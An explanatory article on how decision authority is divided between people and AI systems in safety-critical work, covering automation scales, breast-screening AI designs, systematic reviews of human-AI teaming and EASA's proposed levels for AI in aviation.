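# Human participation and limits on AI roles in safety-critical industries

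## How people and AI systems divide safety-critical work

A safety-critical industry is one in which failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aviation, medicine, rail transport and electricity supply. Organisations in these industries use artificial intelligence (AI) in roles that range from offering advice to acting without human approval, and regulators, manufacturers and employers restrict those roles in different ways. People who argue about how tight the restrictions should be often misunderstand one another because they use vague terms. For example, "human oversight" of a scan-reading system can mean that a radiologist checks every scan, or that an engineer reviews the error figures every few weeks.

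Decision authority is the right to decide what happens in a given case, such as whether a patient comes back for more tests or a reactor shuts down. A person, an AI system, or both together can hold it. Under full AI participation, the AI decides and acts on a whole task without a person approving each case. Under restricted AI participation, a rule limits what the AI may decide, limits the cases or conditions in which it may decide, or requires a person's approval first.

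Automation is an older and broader idea than AI. *Automation* (FAA, 2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote. A relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure, which anyone with the drawings can look up. Many newer AI systems get their rules from data. For example, developers give a program thousands of past mammograms, with the diagnosis later confirmed for each, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can read it from the program afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists this opacity among the reasons AI is harder to oversee than older machines, along with probabilistic outputs and accuracy that can drift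 over time.

The difference affects how well the evidence applies to AI, since decades of research on people and machines concern autopilots and plant controllers. Findings that depend only on human attention and memory probably carry over to AI, but those that depend on an operator knowing the machine's rules may not.

### Levels and stages

The best-known scale for dividing work between person and machine comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, give a later version of the scale, which amounts to this:

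| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a fixed time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
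| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Authority shifts from the person to the system between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless a person acts. From level 6, the action goes ahead unless a person stops it, so an operator's inattention has the same effect as approval.

The scale mostly describes the choice of an action. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens widened it by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own level. A system can gather information (a radar sensor locks on to a target), analyse it (a program projects where a plant's output is heading), choose an action (a planner picks a route around bad weather) and carry the action out. Hornbæk and colleagues distinguish analysing from choosing because a system that chooses must contain assumptions, explicit or hidden, about costs and values. A program can estimate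 the chance that a shadow on a mammogram is cancer, but before it can decide whether to recall the woman, somebody has to settle how many needless recalls are worth one extra cancer found.

A single number for a whole system doesn't show how much of the sensing, analysis, decision-making and action is automated. In the textbook's aircraft example, a system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, and leaves the pilot free to ignore it, is at level 4. One that takes the controls when the pilot fails to react is somewhere from level 5 to 8, depending on how long it waits and what it tells the pilot. Both could sense and analyse the terrain in exactly the same way. A pressure trip in a chemical plant, which acts at once after almost no analysis, ranks far higher on the ten-level scale than a mammogram reader, which does very demanding analysis but decides nothing. A system can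 also work at one level for easy cases and another for hard ones, so that no single number describes it correctly.

Regulators have since drawn up their own scales, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's levels for AI in aviation. All such scales describe designs better than they predict how people will use them. In an exchange with the researcher Kaber about levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from what observers see in practice.

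### In, on and out of the loop

Policy writers more often describe the division of work by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop (roughly levels 1 to 5 on the ten-level scale), a person must act or approve before each decision takes effect. With a human on the loop (roughly levels 6 and 7), the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop (roughly levels 8 to 10), no person approves or watches individual decisions.

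Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match the three arrangements to work in infrastructure. They accept a system with the human out of the loop for balancing the load on an electricity grid, which must happen within milliseconds, too fast for a person, provided the system stays within preset safety limits and has a fallback. For predictive maintenance, they put a human supervisor on the loop. For restoring service after a failure, where a mistake could do major physical harm, they want a person's approval before the system acts. They also describe a fourth arrangement, "human in command", in which people set the goals, the limits and the thresholds for calling a person in, and the AI works only within those. One installation may need several arrangements at once or may switch between them. They based these choices on law, standards and crisis research, and did not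 test whether the choices lead to fewer accidents.

Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer must understand when to intervene and have enough control to do so, and that a badly designed arrangement can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real power to prevent it. They distinguish three goals for human oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is for the overseer to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is for the overseer to spot wrong outputs while the system appears to be working normally. The third is synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

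They also distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. People can therefore still oversee a system that runs with the human out of the loop, but they usually see the pattern of errors after those errors have affected individual patients or passengers.

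### Ways to restrict an AI's role

Designers and regulators can limit an AI's role in several ways, and they usually combine them. Limits on authority determine which decisions the system may make. For example, a system might be allowed to mark suspicious areas on a scan but not decide the result, or to declare scans normal but not recall patients.

Some cases never reach an AI system because they fall outside the limits on its use. In the GEMINI study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI reader inside a routine breast screening service in Aberdeen (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The AI did not read 1,260 examinations, about a tenth of those it could have received, because they met its exclusion criteria. Any gain from the AI is therefore smaller when averaged over all the women who attend.

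A system's operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the conditions in which it is allowed to operate. For a vehicle, these might be certain roads, speeds and weather. For a system that has learned from data, they can include details as small as the software version on a scanner. GEMINI's investigators, for example, paused changes to the mammography machines during the study because earlier work indicated that such changes could affect the AI's performance.

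Some limits concern time. At level 6, the system must give the operator time to veto an action before carrying it out. A rule can also restrict how long automation runs without a break. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift to maintain their skills.

Finally, a rule can require a fallback, either to a person or to a safe state, when something goes wrong. The right choice depends on the process, and a human fallback is not always the more cautious one. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge wrote, the machine should shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. If a failure develops over several minutes, an operator may have time to work out what is happening. If it develops within seconds, as can happen in a pressurised-water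 reactor, the response has to be automatic and reliable. Where engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant.

The fallback can be separate from the AI. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that covers using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. They also note that the EU's AI Act calls for a high-risk system to have, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

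### One mammogram, from two radiologists to none

Breast screening shows these distinctions well because the decision is narrow. A woman without symptoms has an X-ray of each breast, and someone must decide whether to recall her for more tests.

Without AI, many European mammography screening programmes have two radiologists read each examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes the usual procedure there.

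In the process the German study describes, people make all the decisions. Two readers examine the images independently, and if either finds them suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. The programme recalls the woman if the suspicion remains after that meeting.

In its most limited role, the AI only advises. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening programmes and grouped them by the AI's role. In two of the studies, the AI only displayed marks and scores during the ordinary reading, and radiologists made every decision. Timing can restrict advice further. In the German study described in *PRAIM Studie*, a "safety net" alert appeared only after a radiologist had read a scan and judged it unsuspicious while the AI rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist then reconsidered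 the scan and could accept or reject the AI's suggestion.

Sorting is the first role in which the AI makes a decision, because it determines how much human attention each scan gets. A Swedish trial called MASAI used a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. At least one person read every scan, so the AI could not call any result normal by itself. For the 1 per cent of women with the highest risk, however, the AI's score made recall the default unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive.

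An AI can also serve as the second reader, with a vote equal to the radiologist's. In the most common design Sossavi and colleagues found, a disagreement between the two goes to another radiologist or a consensus meeting, so the AI cannot clear or recall a woman against the first reader's opinion. When the two agree, only one person has read the scan instead of two. A simpler variant skips this arbitration and recalls the woman if either reader flags the scan, which lets the AI recall her on its own.

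At the last step, the AI issues a result that no person has checked. In "gate-keeper" designs, it reports the lowest-risk scans as normal and passes the rest to radiologists. One simulation in the review set the cut-off in advance so that about half of all examinations would skip human reading. Some designs also automatically recall women with the highest scores, so people read only the scans in between. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a later prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues used the gate-keeper design. In September 2026, the manufacturer Vara announced European certification for a product that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it.

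No person reviews a scan that such a product clears. The AI's role in the screening programme is still limited, because it may clear only some scans and must leave the rest to people. People also shape the result beforehand by choosing the cut-off. Automatic recalls and automatic clearances carry different risks. If the AI recalls a woman by mistake, the doctors who see her can correct the error. If it wrongly clears her, the error may go unnoticed until she has symptoms or her next screening, which in the UK is three years later.

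This ladder leaves out many possible arrangements. The GEMINI study assessed 17 ways of using one AI tool in one screening service, some live and most in simulation. A claim that AI improves or harms screening means little unless it specifies the arrangement.

### Attention, practice and Bainbridge's argument

A human check on a machine works only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. For example, a radiologist may overlook a visible tumour because the AI did not mark it, or recall a woman over a marked spot that her earlier images show to be old and harmless. Screening services can reduce the opportunity for such errors by controlling when readers see the AI's opinion. In GEMINI, readers saw it only after they had finished the standard reading and any arbitration.

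Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such time to prepare and must act on very little information.

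That observation is part of Bainbridge's larger argument about conventional automation in process plants and on flight decks. Bainbridge wrote that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

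Taking over is even harder, because manual skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault both fade without use, yet operators must step in just when the process is behaving strangely and calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Even a well-practiced operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if engineers installed it because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

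Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Its argument applies unevenly to AI, and fits best where a person must take over a moving process at short notice, as a pilot does. A radiologist reading a still image has no process to stabilise and can take longer over a difficult scan. The concern about practice still applies, since an AI that clears the plainly normal scans leaves radiologists with fewer scans to read and a larger share of doubtful ones. Only measurement can show whether their judgement suffers. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, simulators and better support for the operator, rather than less automation, and thought that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, might need the most spending on training.

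## What systematic reviews have found

Since Bainbridge wrote, researchers have published hundreds of papers on people working with AI, and several teams have tried to collect and sort them. In a systematic review, the reviewers search databases of published research using a defined search and inclusion rules, then report how many articles they kept and why. A scoping review follows similar steps but aims to map a field rather than answer one narrow question. A meta-analysis combines measured effects. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) does this for experiments comparing people, AI and the two together. Most of the reviews below only count and classify papers.

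### The roles AI holds in published studies

*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) is the review that deals most directly with safety-critical work. It examines what part AI plays when people use it in these industries. Three of its four authors work at DNV, a Norwegian assurance and risk management company. The team searched four databases for articles that combined terms for AI, people and interaction with the word "safe" or "safety". They left out the phrase "safety-critical industry" because it had excluded too many relevant articles in trial searches.

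The search produced 640 articles. Three reviewers screened them independently, read 144 in full and kept 24. To qualify, an article had to describe a concrete AI system or at least a proof of concept, apply it in a safety-critical industry, and involve people who used it. Healthcare accounted for 17 of the 24 articles (71 per cent), and no other industry accounted for more than three. All 24 appeared between 2019 and 2023.

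The reviewers then grouped the systems by how much decision authority the AI had:

- In 16 studies, the AI assisted a human decision. One system classified lesions on mammograms for radiologists, for example, and another recommended how many units of red blood cells to give a patient. The user had the final say.
- In four studies, the person and the AI shared authority. The users were drivers and robot operators, and the two sides had roughly equal say over how to drive or when to hand over control.
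- In two studies, the AI was a tool under human control. One was a chatbot for training construction workers to notice hazards, and the other a swarm of small drones that an operator used in a rescue exercise.
- In two studies, the AI was a social robot that responded to people's emotions. One robot accompanied older people through an exercise session, and the other helped people with Parkinson's disease sort their medication.

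Bach and colleagues note that robots that respond to emotion have very little authority, and responding to emotion is a function rather than a level of authority. People therefore kept decision-making authority in 20 of the 24 studies and shared it with AI in four.

None of the 24 studies involved an AI deciding alone, but the inclusion rules made that result almost certain. Bach and colleagues accepted only studies in which people interacted directly with the system. Systems that balance a power grid automatically or clear mammograms without a human check have no such user, so the review would probably have excluded studies of them, however many existed.

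Bach and colleagues think that in practice their four roles probably lie on a scale from 100 per cent human agency, where a person completes the task alone, to 100 per cent AI agency, where the system does. One system can hold different roles in different applications. As in the four-stage model of automation, a job can also include some tasks that the AI does alone and others that it shares with a person.

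A later review with a different search found a similar tendency for AI to advise. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) searched three databases for papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. From 552 records, they selected 53 experimental papers containing 54 studies. The AI advised others in 32 of the studies and managed others in two. Human members managed others in 20 studies and advised others in four.

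*Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* (2024) sorts studies by who helps whom. It covers 91 articles from 2014 to 2023, which the reviewers drew from five databases and limited to higher-ranked journals and conferences. In the most common kind of study, the machine helps the human, typically as a robot that shares a workspace with factory workers. When humans help the machine, they nearly always do so during training. In one such experiment, a supervisor blocked a learning program's catastrophic actions and substituted safe ones. Nobody could watch an entire long training run, so the researchers then trained a second program to imitate the supervisor's blocking decisions. Studies very rarely show people helping a system after its deployment. The reviewers count two examples in the text but list three in the accompanying table.

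This way of sorting shows little about how much authority a machine has. A factory robot that slows down by itself when a worker comes close acts without anyone's approval, yet it counts as assisting a human, just as a system that only displays a warning does. The reviewers also start from the premise that humans should not be replaced in safety-critical systems, so the large number of assisting machines they found cannot be evidence for it.

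### Prototypes, small groups and questionnaires

Most of the systems in these studies were far from everyday use. Bach and colleagues rated each of their 24 on the Technology Readiness Level scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (actual system proven in operation).

| Readiness level | Meaning | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Proven in its operational environment | 0 |
| 8 | Complete and qualified | 4 |
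| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in its operational environment | 0 |
| 6 | Demonstrated in a relevant environment | 3 |
| 5 | Validated in a relevant environment | 1 |
| 4 | Validated in a laboratory | 11 |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | 5 |

Two-thirds of the systems had not progressed beyond the laboratory. The reviewers assigned the ratings themselves because none of the original articles gave one, and they chose the lower level when two seemed to fit. The four systems at level 8 were the construction chatbot, the blood calculator, the exercise robot and a self-diagnosis program called DoctorBot. Even a finished product can be used outside its operating limits. Clinicians could have used the blood calculator for patients it was not designed for, and Bach and colleagues suggest that the interface should detect the type of patient.

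The 24 studies were also small, with between four and 129 users and a mean of about 27. Sixteen relied entirely on what users reported, such as their trust in the system, their preferences or how hard the work felt. Seven combined such reports with objective measures like completion time or heart rate, and one used only eye movements.

Self-reports can be wrong about things that matter for safety. In the drone study, operators found physical controls more demanding than digital ones, but their heart-rate variability showed no increase in mental load. Bach and colleagues also cite an experiment from outside their sample on ways to stop people relying too much on AI advice, in which the designs people trusted and liked best led to worse decisions. Objective measures sometimes conflicted too. In one study in the sample, users worked 35 per cent more efficiently with the AI, while in another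 they took 1 minute 17 seconds longer because they had to interpret and check its output.

Bach and colleagues also point out that research of this kind usually looks at a single session or a short period. A study that lasts an afternoon cannot test whether AI causes the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge feared.

Other reviews cover a different mix of settings but have similar weaknesses. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases for studies of human-AI teaming or collaboration published between January 2015 and August 2025. It found 1,084 records, 957 of them unique, and included 104 peer-reviewed studies with human participants. The largest group, 22 per cent, did not focus on a particular industry, and 19 per cent concerned games. Aviation, military and defence work together made up 12 per cent, emergency response 11 per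 cent, healthcare 9 per cent, and road or other transport 3 per cent. Games are also common in Hughes and Habli's sample, where 17 of the 54 studies used commercial video games and 29 used purpose-built experiments or simulations.

Healthcare makes up 71 per cent of one review and 9 per cent of another. This gap reflects different search terms and inclusion rules more than any change in hospitals between 2023 and 2026. Bach and colleagues included only safety-critical applications, which excluded the games and general office tasks that make up much of the later sample.

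Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that research has moved since 2020 from controlled demonstrations towards applied, higher-stakes settings. They base this partly on a map of keywords, coloured by the average publication year of the papers that use them. "Trust" and "healthcare", for example, appear in newer papers on average than "machine learning". The map is reasonable evidence of what researchers write about, but much weaker evidence of what hospitals or airlines have installed.

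### The few studies of autonomy

Few studies in this literature focus on how much authority to give an AI. Kargarnovin and colleagues assigned each of their 104 studies one main topic. Performance was the most common, with 24 studies, followed by trust with 15. Only eight were mainly about autonomy, by which the reviewers mean how a person and an AI divide control, including when one hands a task to the other or overrides it. Five were mainly about ethics.

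The findings on autonomy are mixed. The clearest result in favour of giving an AI more authority comes from simulated driving, where researchers trained a manager program to switch control between a human and an AI driver only when one of them was about to break a safety rule. This worked better than either the human or the AI driving alone, and it avoided the instability that came with frequent or random switching. The gain therefore came from giving a machine real authority, though only over who drove.

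Other studies found reasons to limit AI's role. Professionals in one study wanted the AI's autonomy to change when legal or ethical stakes were high or the system's confidence was low. They warned that the AI's failures become harder to notice when it is no longer working on the same thing as the person. Research on automated ships raised a related concern about how operators stay oriented when the ship navigates itself. People in a workplace study said working with an AI felt less meaningful than working with another person.

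A pandemic triage simulation, which the reviewers discuss under ethics, directly compared three ways of dividing authority between a team and an AI. In the first, the AI advised and the team decided. In the second, the team passed selected cases to the AI, and in the third, the AI had full control. Teams felt more engaged and more in control in the first two versions, and full automation seemed to make them less sensitive to the moral weight of the decisions. That is a real drawback, but this finding is about how participants felt and doesn't show which version would have saved the most patients.

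Kargarnovin and colleagues cautiously conclude from studies like these that more autonomy can improve performance if it depends on clear conditions, if people can follow what the system is doing, and if a change of control does not make them lose track of the situation. They also report that workers often want different levels of autonomy for different parts of their work. Responders to cyberattacks accepted more autonomy in routine phases than in later ones, where mistakes had more serious consequences. In one critical care study, experts supported full automation of continuous monitoring, provided it was highly reliable, but wanted clinicians to make the final decision on diagnosis.

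It is hard to judge how reliable these findings are because the reviewers did not formally assess the quality of the studies. They explain that the designs varied too much for one scoring system, so they relied on peer review and strict inclusion rules instead. That is a reasonable argument against a single system, but they could have used different tools for different designs. Skipping the assessment also seems inconsistent with their methods section, which gives quality assessment as a reason for choosing a systematic review over a scoping review. As a result, careful and weak experiments count equally, and readers cannot tell whether the results on autonomy conflict because the tasks differed or because some of the studies were poor.

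### One label, several arrangements

Even a count of good studies can mislead if it groups different things under one name. Hughes and Habli classified their 54 studies using a scheme psychologists had developed for human teams. They looked at how much members depend on one another, whether they could swap jobs, who leads, and how they communicate. Five types of team had at least three studies each.

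| Type of team | Studies | How the members divide the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI recommends and one person decides | Classifying photographs |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members do different jobs and share leadership | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer on a simulated reconnaissance flight |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI need each other to finish the task, and one of them leads | Searching for hostages with an AI-piloted drone |
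| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share leadership | Scoring goals in the video game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share leadership | Several people and an AI agreeing on quiz answers |

The remaining 12 studies fell into smaller groups or matched no other study. Hughes and Habli argue that findings from one type may not apply to another. For example, a lesson about sharing leadership from a person and an AI playing *Rocket League* is of little use to a radiologist who receives a recommendation and then decides alone. They also ask whether an AI assistant belongs in a "team" at all, since the person could do the whole task without it. A strict definition, requiring the AI to be more than a tool and to contribute something the person cannot, would remove 25 of their 54 studies.

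The review is limited because one author did the screening and coding, and because the search missed papers that use related terms such as "human-autonomy teaming". The classification also needed some adapting to fit computers. For example, it includes whether team members work in the same place, which is awkward to judge for software.

Gomez and colleagues (2025) classified the exchanges between person and AI rather than the makeup of the team. Kargarnovin and colleagues note that the review proposes seven patterns of interaction. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025) reports that Gomez and colleagues found mostly simplistic patterns in the field and recommended more interactive designs. If simplistic patterns do dominate, there is little evidence on how richer arrangements would perform, such as systems that a person can question or correct during the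 work, and the many studies of simple advice cannot provide it.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, checked how well a paper's title and abstract indicate what kind of evidence it contains. From a map of 419 records, they chose 86 papers to cover a wide range of settings and read them in full. Based on titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 looked like core studies, which have direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After full reading, 36 of the 74 did not qualify. Sixteen of these could help explain a mechanism but had no direct evidence, 12 were background or theory, and in eight the arrangement could not be identified. Four of the 12 papers that had looked marginal turned out to be core studies.

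Two medical papers could both pass for evidence on "human-AI teams in medicine", but only one can show how an AI affects the way clinicians work with one another. In that study, doctors and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive care teams. In the other, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support, so it is evidence about one doctor taking advice.

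Many papers also omit information needed to study authority. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output. This matters because a suggestion that serves as advice when only the decision-maker sees it can become a way of monitoring staff when a manager sees it too.

Shi and colleagues also tried to reproduce their labels by giving two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only the papers' titles and any available abstracts, in four runs in total. All four runs agreed on how to screen 53 of the papers, but 17 of those answers (32 per cent) differed from the labels based on full reading. Agreement between language models that have read only titles and abstracts is therefore poor evidence that they have understood the studies.

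Shi and colleagues chose papers likely to cause confusion, so their figure of 36 out of 74 is not an error rate for the whole field. A paper that left the core group may still be a good study of something else. The labels also involve judgement. When pairs of coders independently classified the human arrangement in the same papers, one pair agreed on nine of 16 and another on seven of 15, before the lead researcher settled the differences. For the reviews by Bach and colleagues and Kargarnovin and colleagues, the audit is a reason for caution about pooling results from different human arrangements. It does not show that they misread their studies, because both teams read full texts.

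Shi and colleagues mention three further reviews from 2026: one by Chung and colleagues on the test environments that researchers use, one by Wang and colleagues on definitions, and one by Gonzalez and colleagues on the conditions under which people and AI make up for each other's weaknesses. As Shi and colleagues describe them, these reviews mainly refine the vocabulary and categories.

### Why a majority of advisory systems does not make advice safer

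Most of these studies give AI an advisory role, which is some evidence that advisory roles are safer, since the researchers may have had good reasons for choosing them. Ali, Thinh and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI hybrids in safety-critical systems*, reviewed air traffic management and found that combined human-AI systems still see limited use there. They attribute this to the high stakes, AI's unpredictable behaviour and its weakness in complex reasoning. Some of the medical users in Bach and colleagues' sample likewise wanted regulatory approval and published validation before they would adopt a system. If experienced people limit AI's role because they have seen how it fails, the small number of autonomous systems partly reflects expert opinion.

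But expert opinion about risk is not a measurement of risk, and it can become outdated. Ali and colleagues' April 2025 remark about reasoning applies to the systems of that time.

The counts also have simpler explanations. A review that requires systems to have a direct user leaves out those that don't. Advice is also easy to study, because a researcher can show people an AI's answer and record whether they change their own. In 18 of Hughes and Habli's studies, the human's job was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. Letting an AI act alone on real patients or passengers would need far more permission and preparation, and would offer less to researchers who study human behaviour. We would therefore expect advisory systems to dominate the literature whether or not they were safer than autonomous ones, so their majority is almost no evidence for either view.

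The counts also do not show how common a role is in industry. A review counts a prototype that four people tried the same as a product used in hundreds of hospitals. Companies can install a system without publishing anything about it, and researchers may lose interest once a technology becomes routine. Bach and colleagues left out reports from outside the academic literature, which probably contain much of the evidence about working systems. Lists of approved medical devices come closer to showing what is on the market, although they do not show how often anyone uses a device. Measuring how common a role is would require surveying workplaces or counting the decisions that each kind of system handles.

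Measuring safety requires an accident rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use, such as flights, scans or hours of operation. A count of articles contains neither figure. The experiments behind the articles are also too small to reveal rare failures. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or about 11 per cent for 27 trials. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A participant may handle many cases, so 27 users can supply more than 27 trials, but the studies in these reviews would still need to be vastly larger to measure the risk of the rare disasters that most concern safety-critical industries.

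AI that only gives advice also carries risks. Bach and colleagues warn that clinicians find it very hard to ignore an AI's output once they have seen it, even though they are free to reject it. In a busy hospital, staff may accept a confident recommendation instead of relying on their training. An advisory system may then make many of the decisions in practice, even though each is recorded as a human decision.

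These reviews also cannot show that a fuller role for AI would be safe. The fact that they contain hardly any accidents caused by AI acting alone is weak evidence, because they cover hardly any cases of AI acting alone. To compare the roles, researchers would have to give the same AI different amounts of authority over similar cases and count the resulting harm, including harm from delays and from problems that everyone missed. The driving and triage simulations come closest to that design, but they put no lives at risk.

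## Roles allowed to AI in aviation, rail, shipping and road transport

Regulators' documents show what AI may do in service more directly than research papers do, because regulators decide whether a system can operate and on what conditions. In transport, some of the most detailed guidance on machine learning comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU. Rail, shipping and road transport have their own scales for classifying automation, whether or not it uses machine learning.

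### EASA's levels of AI

In March 2024, EASA published a six-step scale that shows how much authority the human user of a machine-learning system keeps. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The scale appears in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which offers guidance to companies that want approval for these systems and is not binding law.

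| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Sorting incoming information for the user |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency that the user can accept or change |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Continuing an automatic landing, which the pilot can break off |
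| 2B, collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions fairly independently | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a person can override it after an alert | Limited | Flying a fleet of drones under one operator, who can end a drone's flight |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Operations with nobody in the loop |

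In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for systems that collect and analyse information but do not interact directly with users or contribute to decisions.

The largest change comes between Levels 2B and 3A. The user oversees the system throughout at Level 2 and must be able to intervene in its decisions or actions, but at Level 3A watches from a distance and can override the system only when safety requires it. EASA expects Levels 1 and 2 not to affect current accountability rules, but says Level 3 will need separate consideration of who is accountable for the system's decisions.

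EASA uses the term "full" authority generously at Level 2A. The system may decide to continue a landing and carry it out, but EASA still counts the pilot's authority as full because the pilot can check each decision and go around. On the older ten-level scale, such a system could be at level 6 or 7, where inattention counts as approval. EASA's label describes what the pilot is able to do and doesn't cover whether a tired pilot would do it.

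EASA assigns each system a fixed AI level. If a system can work at several levels, it gets the highest one, and an applicant in doubt must assume the higher level. A drone controller that usually asks for approval but can also act alone would therefore have to meet the requirements for acting alone even when it asks for approval.

EASA limits AI according to how much harm a failure could do, as well as how much authority the AI has. Aviation engineers give software and hardware a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially refuse machine-learning components at levels A and B. For systems that learn from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience with its guidance and that some methods for showing compliance do not yet exist for the most critical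 functions.

These limits apply regardless of how much authority the system has. A display that only advises the pilot could be barred if a wrong reading might cause a crash, and a system that acts on its own could be allowed if its failure would be a minor nuisance.

The uses of AI that EASA describes are still modest. By May 2023, EASA was already applying its first concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules don't cover. In its 2026 conference paper, the agency said the industry was still exploring AI to assist aircrew and air traffic controllers, plan maintenance and analyse safety data, and it expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". At an EASA event in August 2025, Boeing presented research on AI that taxis an aircraft, and Lufthansa presented research on a troubleshooting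 assistant built on a large language model (EASA, 2025). Both projects were research partnerships with the agency, not approvals for use on passenger flights.

Conventional automation in aircraft already has more authority than AI is allowed. Autopilots fly most of a long flight, some airliners can steer themselves away from a collision while the autopilot is on, and emergency systems can land certain small aircraft if the pilot collapses. A regulator can check each written rule in these systems against a requirement.

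### From guidance to binding rules

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The proposal is a general framework covering data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal in 2026 would write the framework into the regulations for each branch of aviation. EASA does not appear to have published that second proposal by September 2026, since its conference paper that month listed the agency's recent AI work without mentioning it.

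Level 3 is at an earlier stage. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge). According to an unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA proposes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate computer system does the monitoring in place of a person. Delegated oversight might well catch faults, but it is human oversight only in the sense that people designed it.

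The same summary describes a proposed "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, an AI system that demonstrably made flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic. This would be an important change for anyone arguing for a larger AI role, because evidence of a system's benefits would count towards its certification.

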